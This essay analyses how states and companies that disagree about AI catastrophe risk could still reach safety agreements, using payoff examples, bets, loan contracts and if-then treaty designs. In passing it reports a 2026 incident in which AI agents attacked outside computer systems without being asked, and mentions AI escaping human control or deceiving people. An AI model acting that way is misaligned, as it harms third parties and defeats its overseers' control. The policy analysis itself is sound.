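# AI safety agreements between parties who disagree about the risk

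## How different estimates of AI risk block an agreement

In an AI safety agreement, states or companies accept limits on how they develop or use advanced artificial intelligence to lower the chance of serious harm. These limits may include compulsory testing before release, a ceiling on the computing power used to train a new model, or a pause in development. The harms range from cyberattacks and engineered pandemics to AI systems that escape human control. Every limit places some burden on those who accept it. For example, three months of testing can delay a product's sale by three months. Whether a limit is worth accepting depends heavily on how likely the harm is, and the parties whose agreement would matter most give very different estimates of that likelihood.

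Here, a *pessimist* is a party that thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify costly precautions, and an *optimist* is a party that thinks one is unlikely. The labels describe only beliefs about danger. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a pessimist in this sense, even though he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years. Some optimists are unimpressed by the technology.

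### Safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a public good as one that is available to all and that one party can use without leaving less for the others. Its examples include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition well. If one company holds back a dangerous model, its rivals and people in countries with no AI industry are safer too, but the company bears the whole cost of the delay and cannot charge them for the benefit. The paper therefore warns that markets may supply too little safety.

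The free-rider problem applies only partly to AI safety. Some safety work pays for itself because customers prefer a model that does what they ask, so the developer keeps that part of the benefit. A very large state might also have so much at stake that it would pay for precautions alone, even though everyone else would benefit too. But where several developers could each cause the same disaster, one developer's restraint does not remove the danger from the others.

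Free-riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, writing about a 2023 call for a pause in AI development, used the example of a city subway that residents fund through small taxes. Each resident wants the subway, but would do slightly better by dodging the tax and riding anyway. If enough residents reason this way, the city gets no subway. The problem is worse for AI companies, because a company that slows down alone may also lose its market. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said no company could slow down by itself because of competitive pressure.

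A treaty is the usual remedy for free-riding. Each party agrees to contribute only if the others do, so a party that holds back loses the good. This works if every party values the good more than what it must contribute. A free-rider values safety that much but hopes others will provide it. A party that thinks the risk is low may not value safety enough to contribute, even if everyone else does.

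### A worked example

Suppose two parties would each lose 10,000 units in a catastrophe. A constraint on AI development would make each of them lose 100 units and, if both adopt it, would halve the chance of catastrophe. The pessimist puts that chance at 10% and the optimist puts it at 0.1%. The value of the constraint to a party is the chance of catastrophe, times the loss, times the share of the risk it removes. That is 0.10 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 500 units for the pessimist and 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 5 units for the optimist.

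| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the constraint | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss without the constraint | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected loss that the constraint prevents | 500 | 5 |
| Cost of the constraint | 100 | 100 |
| Net result of signing | +400 | −95 |

Two pessimists would each gain 400 units from an unconditional treaty, which binds both sides from the first day whatever happens. They would still have to stop each other from cheating, but both would want the treaty. If one party is an optimist, it would refuse to sign, because it expects to lose 95 units even if everybody complies perfectly. Better inspections and heavier penalties therefore do not help.

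The optimist sincerely believes the risk is below 10%, so it prefers walking out to giving way. A bluffer would privately accept the 10% estimate and talk the risk down to get better terms, but it would eventually give way because walking out would leave it 400 units worse off. The two sound alike in a negotiation, and a pessimist who mistakes a sincere optimist for a bluffer will wait for a concession the optimist won't make.

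In the example, a party signs only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 2%, the break-even point (0.02 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 100). The optimist would accept a measure that halved the risk if it meant giving up less than 5 units, so the parties may still agree on measures that require smaller sacrifices. These numbers are crude because they hold only if both parties give up the same amount and both believe the constraint works, and a real optimist may well doubt that it works.

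Restraint also depends on the size of the risk in more elaborate models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would want to depart from. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria. When the risk is high, only holding back is, and no treaty is needed. The model assumes that both firms know the same risk. A firm that sincerely believed the risk was low would expect racing to be the only equilibrium, whatever its rival thought.

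Much thinking about AI agreements leaves out parties who disagree about the risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, finds that an agreement between two players could be stable if both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. It starts at that level because states that see very little risk are unlikely to make a serious effort to coordinate. This is a reasonable basis for excluding pairs in which both states see little risk, but it doesn't address pairs in which only one does.

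Sharing an estimate of the risk would not remove every obstacle to an agreement either. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins both sides. The loss from ruin lowers the payoff from deploying first and the payoff from coming second by the same amount, so it cancels out when a party compares them, and the party races however large the loss. This result depends on the rival deploying anyway, which a binding treaty would prevent, so it is a stronger argument against expecting voluntary restraint than against treaties. Tan adds that a party that thinks itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to go first, equal to the loss from ruin times the difference in their chances of a safe deployment. With a loss of 10,000 units, a party that rates its own chance at 95% and its rival's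 at 90% would see a benefit of 500 units in deploying first.

### How far apart the parties are

On 14 September 2026, US president Donald Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He argued that limits on AI would please only China. But China, like Europe, was calling for guardrails at the time, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026).

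Company leaders disagreed at least as much. Amodei had published the essay on pacing two days before Trump's post. The essay described an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A week after the post, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported the reply of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang accepted that safety is a legitimate concern but regarded it mainly as a matter for engineers, and put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero.

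Huang also suspected that the people giving the warnings had hidden motives. Such suspicion is common, and there are some grounds for it on both sides. Nvidia earns more when AI companies build faster. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubting that the call was genuine. Financial interests probably influence these estimates, but researchers with less money at stake also disagree widely, so interests probably don't explain the whole gap.

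The best recent figures on researchers come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute panel survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An older survey, from 2023, shows some of the spread that medians hide. Its 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with the ones from an audience at Harvard University, whose mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an evening on AI risk are hardly a fair sample, but their answers show how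 much the estimates depend on who is asked.

Discussion may not be enough to bring the two sides to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited eleven sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent track records, and eleven concerned experts, and had them read, debate and forecast for eight weeks. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their change to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but one of the best would be expected to close only about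 5% of it.

Disagreement about AI risk can persist despite goodwill, effort and good information, as it did among these twenty-two people. They were picked because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how common such disagreement is. Still, negotiators who wait for a shared estimate of the risk may wait a long time.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Parties that agree on the chance of catastrophe may still differ in their values, that is, in how bad they think it would be compared with other things they care about. A party might accept the pessimist's 10% but count the loss as 1,000 units instead of 10,000. The constraint is then worth 50 units to it but requires giving up 100, so it refuses, as the optimist does. In the models of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states race when they fear a rival's victory more than a shared disaster, even if both sides admit that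 the race will probably end badly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could raise that to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations would find this gamble appalling, even if they agreed on every probability with someone who would accept it. However, the calculation only compares launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay and further safety work, waiting some years is often better, so even people who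 share these values might sign an agreement that constrains AI development for a short time.

Evidence can narrow a disagreement about facts but does much less for one about values, and the two are easy to confuse. In the 2026 expert survey, the median chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, both below the 2% break-even point of the worked example. With rapid progress, the figure for 2100 was 10%, far above that point. So a government that looks four years ahead could be an optimist and one that looks seventy years ahead a pessimist, even if both read the same forecast.

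### Two kinds of optimist

Optimists about the facts also differ in why they think the risk is low. The chance of catastrophe during the life of an agreement is roughly the chance that very powerful AI arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. An optimist can estimate 0.1% either because they doubt that such AI will arrive in that time or because they doubt that it would cause a catastrophe.

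Optimists can reach the same low estimate of AI risk for different reasons. Some doubt that powerful AI will come soon. They might put the chance of its arrival at 1% and the danger if it arrives at 10%, for an overall risk of 0.1%. Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep improving without any great leap, is close to this position. Others expect powerful AI soon but think it will be safe. They might put the chance of arrival at 50% and the danger at 0.2%, which also gives 0.1%. Huang is closer to this second position.

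Today both optimists refuse the treaty. If powerful AI clearly arrives, the first optimist's estimate of the danger jumps to 10%, the constraint becomes worth 500 units to it, and it wants to sign. The second optimist's estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, so it values the constraint at 10 units and still refuses. Only evidence that the systems themselves are dangerous would change its mind.

Recent progress in AI has weakened the case of optimists who expect it to advance slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI matching strong professionals at nearly all desk work exists. Their median date for it, if it came, was 2050. They also forecast that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that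 take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. As AI improves, the remaining optimists will increasingly be people who think it is safe.

Real people mix the two positions. The sceptics in the 2023 debate gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Pessimists also differ among themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible and expects that making AI safe will require many years of slowdown, while Amodei rejects a general pause.

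### Agreements without a common estimate

Three designs are meant to get an optimist to sign an agreement without first changing its mind about the risk. An if-then obligation takes effect only when an agreed piece of evidence, the trigger, appears. Time limits with scheduled reviews either end a constraint on a set date unless the parties renew it, or require them to reconsider it at a set time. A side payment gives the optimist money, technology, access or another benefit for accepting the constraint. The questions are how much these terms, alone or together, can reduce the obstacle that disagreement about the risk poses to an agreement, and whether what the pessimist gets is still worth having.

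## How two parties who disagree about a risk can both gain from a contract

People can sometimes strike a deal because they disagree about the future. A farmer who expects a glut and a merchant who expects a shortage can agree today on a price for grain delivered in the autumn, and both will expect to gain. In a *belief-contingent contract* like this one, what each party gives or receives depends on an event that the parties assign different probabilities.

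### The range of odds that suits both sides

Suppose the event is a warning, meaning some observable sign that AI has become dangerous. The pessimist gives the warning a probability of *p* and the optimist gives it a lower probability, *q*. In the simplest contract, the optimist pays the pessimist an amount *y* if the warning comes, and the pessimist pays the optimist an amount *x* if it doesn't. The pessimist expects to gain if *p* × *y* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *x*. The optimist expects to gain if (1 − *q*) × *x* is greater than *q* × *y*. Both therefore expect to gain whenever

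*q* / (1 − *q*) < *x* / *y* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

The left side is the odds the optimist assigns to a warning, and the right side is the odds the pessimist assigns. There is a gap between them whenever *p* is greater than *q*, and it grows with the disagreement.

We can use the numbers from the worked example if we assume that the warning comes exactly when a catastrophe would otherwise follow, so that *p* is 10% and *q* is 0.1%. If the optimist stakes 100 units, both parties expect to gain if the pessimist stakes between about 0.1 and 11.1 units. At 5 units, the pessimist expects to gain 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 5 = 5.5 units and the optimist expects to gain 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 100 = 4.9 units. The contract only transfers money between them, so both can expect a profit only because they use different probabilities.

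The parties can also stake things other than money. Suppose they agree that if the warning comes, both will adopt the constraint on AI development from the worked example. The optimist would lose 100 units by complying, the same as its stake in the cash bet, but it thinks it will almost certainly never have to comply. Once the warning has come, the constraint halves the chance of losing 10,000 units, which is worth 5,000 units to the pessimist, or 4,900 after subtracting what it loses by complying. In return, the pessimist would be willing to give up as much as 544 units if no warning comes (0.90 × 544 ≈ 0.10 × 4,900), perhaps by agreeing to let an existing testing requirement lapse.

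Safety effort also protects the party that supplies it. The optimist estimates that it would gain 0.001 × 4,900 = 4.9 units from the conditional constraint but lose 95 units from an unconditional one. It would therefore agree to the conditional constraint even if the pessimist gave it nothing in return. If-then obligations in AI depend on this difference. In practice, a warning may come too late or be a false alarm, and either would make the bargain worse than calculated here.

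### What the other side's willingness reveals

Someone who is offered generous odds on a horse race has reason to wonder what the other bettor knows about the horse. Similarly, a belief-contingent contract works only if the parties still disagree after each has considered what the other might know. Two results in economic theory suggest that their disagreement often should not persist.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same priors (the probabilities they assign before any evidence arrives) and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The intuition, as the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain in a passage quoted by Econlib, is that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything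 that person knows. They add that the result needs many strong assumptions.

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) extended this reasoning to trade. In their example, two people consider betting a dollar on whether A or B is true. The first wins if it is A, and the second if it is B. There is a clue, numbered 1 to 5, but each person learns only roughly which one it is. Both know this whole table.

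| Clue | Chance of this clue and A | Chance of this clue and B | What the first person learns | What the second person learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. The first person knows only that it is 3 or 4, and so thinks A is twice as likely as B. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so thinks B is twice as likely as A. Because they disagree about the odds, both want to bet.

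Each person should reconsider on learning that the other is willing to bet. If the clue were 5, the first person would know it and refuse, because clue 5 strongly favours B. So if the second person had learned "4 or 5" and found the first willing to bet, the second could infer that the clue was 4, which favours A, and would refuse. The first person, who has learned "3 or 4", can therefore infer that if the second is willing to bet, the clue must be 3, which makes A and B equally likely. The second person reaches the same conclusion by starting from clue 1. Neither now expects a profit, so anyone who even slightly dislikes risk will decline.

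The general theorem allows traders to have different priors, but it assumes that they have already made every deal those differences make possible and that they agree on how to interpret new information. Private information then gives them no further reason to trade. States with different priors about AI have never had a market in which to trade on them, so they have yet to make most of these deals. Parties who interpret the same public evidence differently can also find new deals after it arrives.

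It therefore matters whether optimists and pessimists about AI disagree because they have different information or because they started from different assumptions. The 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned experts suggests the second, since sharing arguments did little to narrow their disagreement. But some disagreements about AI come from private information. If a developer offers to halt work if its next model fails a certain test, a regulator should ask whether the developer has already run the test.

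### An event that both sides can check

The parties must also be able to agree on whether the event has happened. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, while Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, suspects that it will transform the world economy for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out a bet in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if events such as an enormous rise in world output occur by the end of 2044. Official statistics might miss such a change, so the outcome depends on what Caplan finds plausible, which makes him the judge of whether he has lost. That may be fine for two people who trust each other and have $5,000 at stake, but rival states would probably not accept it.

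Even a bet on a simple event can need detailed terms. Caplan has another bet, with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on whether AI will end the world before 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. The terms still provide for a third party to settle ambiguous cases, and they cover the possibility that the inflation index becomes unreliable or that an AI is deceiving everyone about whether the world has ended. An AI treaty would have to define something much less obvious than human extinction, such as a dangerous capability in a model that only its developer can examine.

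### Collecting after a catastrophe

The bet with Yudkowsky also has a payment problem. In an ordinary bet the loser pays afterwards, but if AI kills everyone, Yudkowsky can't collect. Caplan, the sceptic, therefore paid in advance, as he explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and if the world still exists on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

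This makes the bet a loan that lapses if the world ends. Doubling the money in thirteen years requires a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that. But a bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so a pessimist choosing between the bet and a bank loan should take whichever is cheaper, whatever the chance of doom. We can therefore infer little about either man's beliefs from the terms of the bet.

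Later versions of this bet cost the pessimist more. In 2024 Greg Colbourn, an investor whose median date for human extinction was just after the start of 2028, accepted €10,000 and promised to repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The interest rate was about 21% a year above inflation. Readers of the post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* told him that he could borrow more cheaply. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has since given Colbourn $250 in return for a promise of $500 in 2030.

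The €10,000 went to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Colbourn thought the money could do more good there in 2024 than twice as much could at the end of 2027. Early money is worth having for someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe happens anyway.

But paying early moves the risk to the optimist, who has to trust the pessimist to repay years later. The sceptic in the 2024 bet calculated that it was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the promised sum, and he relied largely on what he knew of Colbourn. Colbourn had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract secured on his house. He could have locked up the repayment in advance as a guarantee, but one reader pointed out that a pessimist gains little from receiving €10,000 if he must first lock up €20,000.

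The conditional treaty largely avoids this problem. In the scenario the pessimist fears, an early enough warning triggers the optimist's safety effort before the harm occurs, and neither side has to lend the other anything. If the warning comes too late, the pessimist is no better off than someone who bet on the end of the world and can't collect.

### Loans, takeovers and a temperature tax

Belief-contingent contracts are common in business, and the most detailed evidence on them comes from lending. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) models founders who borrow to start a firm. Half of all projects are bad. Realistic founders know this, but optimists are certain that theirs is good. A good project always produces cash early, while a bad one does so only sometimes. A short-term loan falls due at that point, and a founder who can't repay it loses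 control of the firm to the lender. If one bad project in five produced early cash, a realist would see a 40% chance of losing the firm. An optimist sees no chance of losing it, so they willingly agree to give up control if they can't repay, and a more realistic lender offers better terms in exchange. The model predicts that optimists will choose short-term loans and realists long-term ones.

The data fit the prediction. According to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, the two economists matched surveys of people who started French businesses in 1994 and 1998 with tax records up to 2000, covering about 23,000 firms. They compared the growth founders had expected with the growth that followed. Founders who had expected too much growth used more short-term debt, and the published version of the study, Landier and Thesmar (2009), found that this held after allowing for each firm's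 risk. Augustin Landier said of the short-term contract, "We disagree, but we're able to bridge this gap."

A founder whose firm fell short of their forecast may have been unlucky rather than optimistic, and a demanding loan could itself have slowed the firm's growth. To address this, the study replaced founders' early forecast errors with the ones they made three years later, and still found a large effect. That works only if the later errors are not connected to the original loan in some other way, which is hard to be sure of. I would be surprised if the whole correlation were an accident, but it probably misstates the size of the true effect.

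Loan covenants follow a similar pattern. A covenant is a promise, such as keeping debts below a certain level, that gives the lender extra rights if the borrower breaks it. *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes research in which optimistic managers choose tighter covenants, an effect that disappears if the manager and the lender have the same priors. In both cases, an optimist accepts a harsh term because it expects the term never to apply. A government or company that is confident about AI might accept strict obligations that take effect after a warning for the same reason. However, borrowers sign under courts that can make them pay, while states mostly sign agreements without that kind of enforcement.

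In company takeovers, buyers and sellers often disagree about a firm's prospects. An *earn-out* helps them agree on a deal by making part of the price depend on later results. Suppose a buyer promises an extra $40 million if sales reach a target. If the seller thinks this has an 80% chance of happening and the buyer thinks 20%, the promise is worth an expected $32 million to the seller and costs the buyer an expected $8 million. This arrangement can go wrong because the buyer runs the firm after the sale and can influence whether it reaches the target.

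In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion, and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones. It then made Auris's main robot compete with one of its own projects and later combined the two. The sellers sued, and in 2024 a Delaware court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay them more than $1 billion, a judgment the company appealed. Like Johnson & Johnson, an AI developer whose payments depended on safety tests it ran itself could influence how much it owed.

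In 2007, the economist Ross McKitrick proposed a contract of this kind for climate policy, based on a measurement that no single party could control. His carbon tax would follow the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the lower atmosphere over the tropics, where climate models predicted strong warming. The tax per tonne of carbon dioxide would be $20 times the three-year average rise above a baseline, in degrees Celsius, so a rise of half a degree would give a tax of $10. Both sides could support the tax because people who expected little warming thought it would stay low, and people who expected a lot thought it would rise.

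No government has adopted the tax, so there is no record of how it would work. Its main weakness is delay. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after its release, so a tax that rises only after the temperature does is too low in the years when cutting emissions would help most. An AI warning based on damage already done would have the same weakness, and after a sudden catastrophe there might be no time to catch up.

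### The objection from spurious unanimity

Such a contract may not be good even if both parties want it. Economists usually hold that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too, a rule called the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the rule fails when people want the same thing for incompatible reasons.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants it because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end the country's old way of life. The other group treasures that way of life and wants the bridge because they expect only a little extra convenience from it. Mongin thinks an outside body shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the starker example of two sides that agree to go to war because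 both are confident.

The argument assumes that an outside observer needs a reason to endorse an option. People's preference for it isn't itself a reason, because preferences can rest on mistakes or passing tastes. The observer may draw reasons only from the people concerned, not from its own opinions. If their reasons contradict each other, the observer can't choose between them, and so has no reason to endorse the option, even if everyone wants it.

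The last premise is the easiest to dispute. A mediator with good evidence of its own about AI risk could use it to judge a contract, whatever the parties' reasons were. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's unanimous decision is legitimate because it is theirs. Two states could therefore be entitled to sign a contract that rests on incompatible beliefs, even though their signatures wouldn't prove that it makes both of them better off.

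*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test for whether a deal appeals to both parties only because they disagree. Both must want the deal given their own beliefs, and there must be a single set of probabilities at which both would still want it. A bet on the price of oil fails, because no set of probabilities makes both sides profitable. A deal in which an entrepreneur gives an investor half the profits in return for $1 million passes, even if she puts the chance of success at 90% and he puts it at 30%. In this example, both would gain at any shared estimate above about 18%.

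The test is lenient because the shared probabilities can be ones that nobody holds. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter version, which requires each party to think the deal is good for both. In the paper's example, an entrepreneur will work sixteen hours a day for three years on a project she thinks has a 90% chance of success. Her investor puts the chance at 30% and is happy to fund her, but would tell his own daughter not to take on such a project. The deal passes the lenient test but fails the stricter one, because the investor thinks it is bad for the entrepreneur.

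### Whether the objection applies to a safety treaty

We can apply both tests to the worked example. The table shows what each party would gain or lose if both believed the pessimist's estimate of 10%, and if both believed the optimist's estimate of 0.1%.

| Contract | Both believe 10%: pessimist / optimist | Both believe 0.1%: pessimist / optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bet, 100 units against 5 | +5.5 / −5.5 | −4.9 / +4.9 |
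| Constraint if the warning comes | +490 / +490 | +4.9 / +4.9 |
| The same constraint, and the pessimist pays 100 units if no warning comes | +400 / +580 | −95 / +105 |

The cash bet fails both tests because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The conditional constraint passes both because it leaves each party better off if the warning comes and no worse off if it doesn't, so any chance of a warning above zero is enough to justify it. Both parties also have the same reason to sign, since each would want protection if the danger turned out to be real. By Gilboa and colleagues' formal definition, a bet only redistributes what the parties already have, whereas the conditional constraint prevents losses. Both parties can therefore improve on their starting position, so the no-trade theorem doesn't rule the constraint out.

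The parties can't agree on an unconditional constraint because they disagree about the risk, but they don't need to disagree to gain from the conditional treaty. Two pessimists would gain from it too.

The last contract in the table, which adds a payment of 100 units, passes the lenient test because both parties gain at 10%. It fails the strict test because the optimist accepts the payment while believing that the protection the pessimist gets in return is worth only about 5 units. Most of the payment is a bet on the risk added to the treaty. With a payment of less than about 4.9 units, the contract would pass the strict test too.

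These results also assume that both parties trust the warning and believe the constraint works. An optimist who expects any warning to be a false alarm sees only the burden of complying, and will want something in return. The contract could still pass the lenient test, because both might gain if the pessimist were right about the warning, but part of the expected gain would then come from the disagreement. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that a test built on a single set of probabilities may be too narrow for people who can't settle on precise probabilities, as many people can't with AI.

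People who bet their own money on a mistaken belief harm mainly themselves. Gilboa and colleagues consider the case for restricting bets strongest when an institution, such as a pension fund, bets on behalf of people who did not choose its beliefs. Governments negotiating over AI act for whole populations, and many of their citizens disagree with them about the danger. A government can more easily defend a treaty to those citizens if the treaty would benefit them under the opposition's estimate of the risk as well as its own.

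## If-then obligations and why an optimist might sign them

The conditional constraint in the previous section is an if-then obligation. Both parties adopt it only if a warning comes, and that warning is its trigger. The name comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which asked major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until governments had regulations ready. Each company would list the safety measures it would take if it found particular dangerous capabilities in its systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these commitments are now a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

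### The parts of an if-then obligation

Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, wrote a detailed primer on how such a promise would work. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published it in September 2024. The primer's main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, but an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone.

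Karnofsky's trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. Without this detail, the parties could argue for years about whether a model offers "meaningful assistance".

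*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out what makes a good trigger. The capability should be one that could arrive fairly soon and do enormous damage, with at least a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult to put in place, because if easy precautions are enough, developers can take them now. Of the six triggers Karnofsky suggests, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and one is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

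The obligation also needs a test for whether a model has reached the trigger. Ideally, researchers would ask one group of novices to make a weapon with the model's help and another to try without it, but nobody can run that experiment safely. They can instead set similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, or quiz the model on biology. A model that fails an easy quiz is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may still be unable to guide anyone through the real work, so easy tests become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky proposes that developers also prepare *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run within a year or so. If a model passed those, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous capability, and the developer should act as if the model might have it.

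Under the companies' voluntary policies, the developer usually decides what the results mean and also has to pay for the safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, describes how this gives a developer an incentive not to declare that its model has reached a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that outside auditors, and eventually regulators, could judge the results instead.

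In Karnofsky's example, the developer must ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Both safeguards must be in place by the time the model acquires the capability. Tests can't identify that moment exactly, so the obligation can include a buffer and start when results suggest the model is getting close. A developer that misses the deadline may not release or even store the model, since otherwise it could carry on without the safeguards. To comply, it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear.

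Some versions add an escape clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposes letting a developer continue its work if its rivals are creating unacceptable risks and it has tried every other way to stop them. The developer would have to admit publicly that its own work was no longer safe.

### A conditional treaty between states

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply this approach to states in two stages. The first stage begins when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model. AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test advanced AI, would choose this threshold and revise it over time. A developer that crossed it could continue training, but would have to let the institutes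 test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

The second stage begins if the institutes conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk. The state must then make sure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. States could check on each other through customs data, inspections and remote monitoring of data centres.

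Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, so it makes sense to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. The treaty's condition for a pause is harder to apply because it depends on a judgement about risk, which is what the parties disagree about. Karnofsky's trigger depends instead on what a model can do.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could require developers to prove that the risk is below a fixed number, as happens in other dangerous industries. They cite the US goal for nuclear reactors, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the treaty used the same number for an AI catastrophe and ran for ten years. The optimist's 0.1% is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is at the limit. The pessimist's 10% is about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the limit. The two parties could agree on the limit and the test results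 and still disagree about whether to pause.

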